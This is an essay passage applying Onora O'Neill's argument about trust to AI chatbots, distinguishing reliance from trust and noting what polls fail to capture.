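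O'Neill noticed the same mismatch long before chatbots. People told pollsters that they distrusted hospital consultants but grew angry when their operations were delayed. She argues that actions are better evidence of trust than words if people have alternatives, since anyone who seriously distrusts tap water can boil it or buy bottled water. Using a service shows very little about trust if people have no alternative. For example, a customer whose bank has replaced its helpline with a chatbot will use the chatbot whether or not she trusts it.

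O'Neill tends to conclude that people trust more than they admit. People may also rely on AI without trusting it. Someone can use a chatbot every day to draft emails, read each one before sending it, and never ask it about medicines. With use she will see more of its mistakes, and her trust may fall because she has learned what it does badly. It may also fall because she dislikes a chief executive she has seen on television, and a pollster would record the same answer in both cases.
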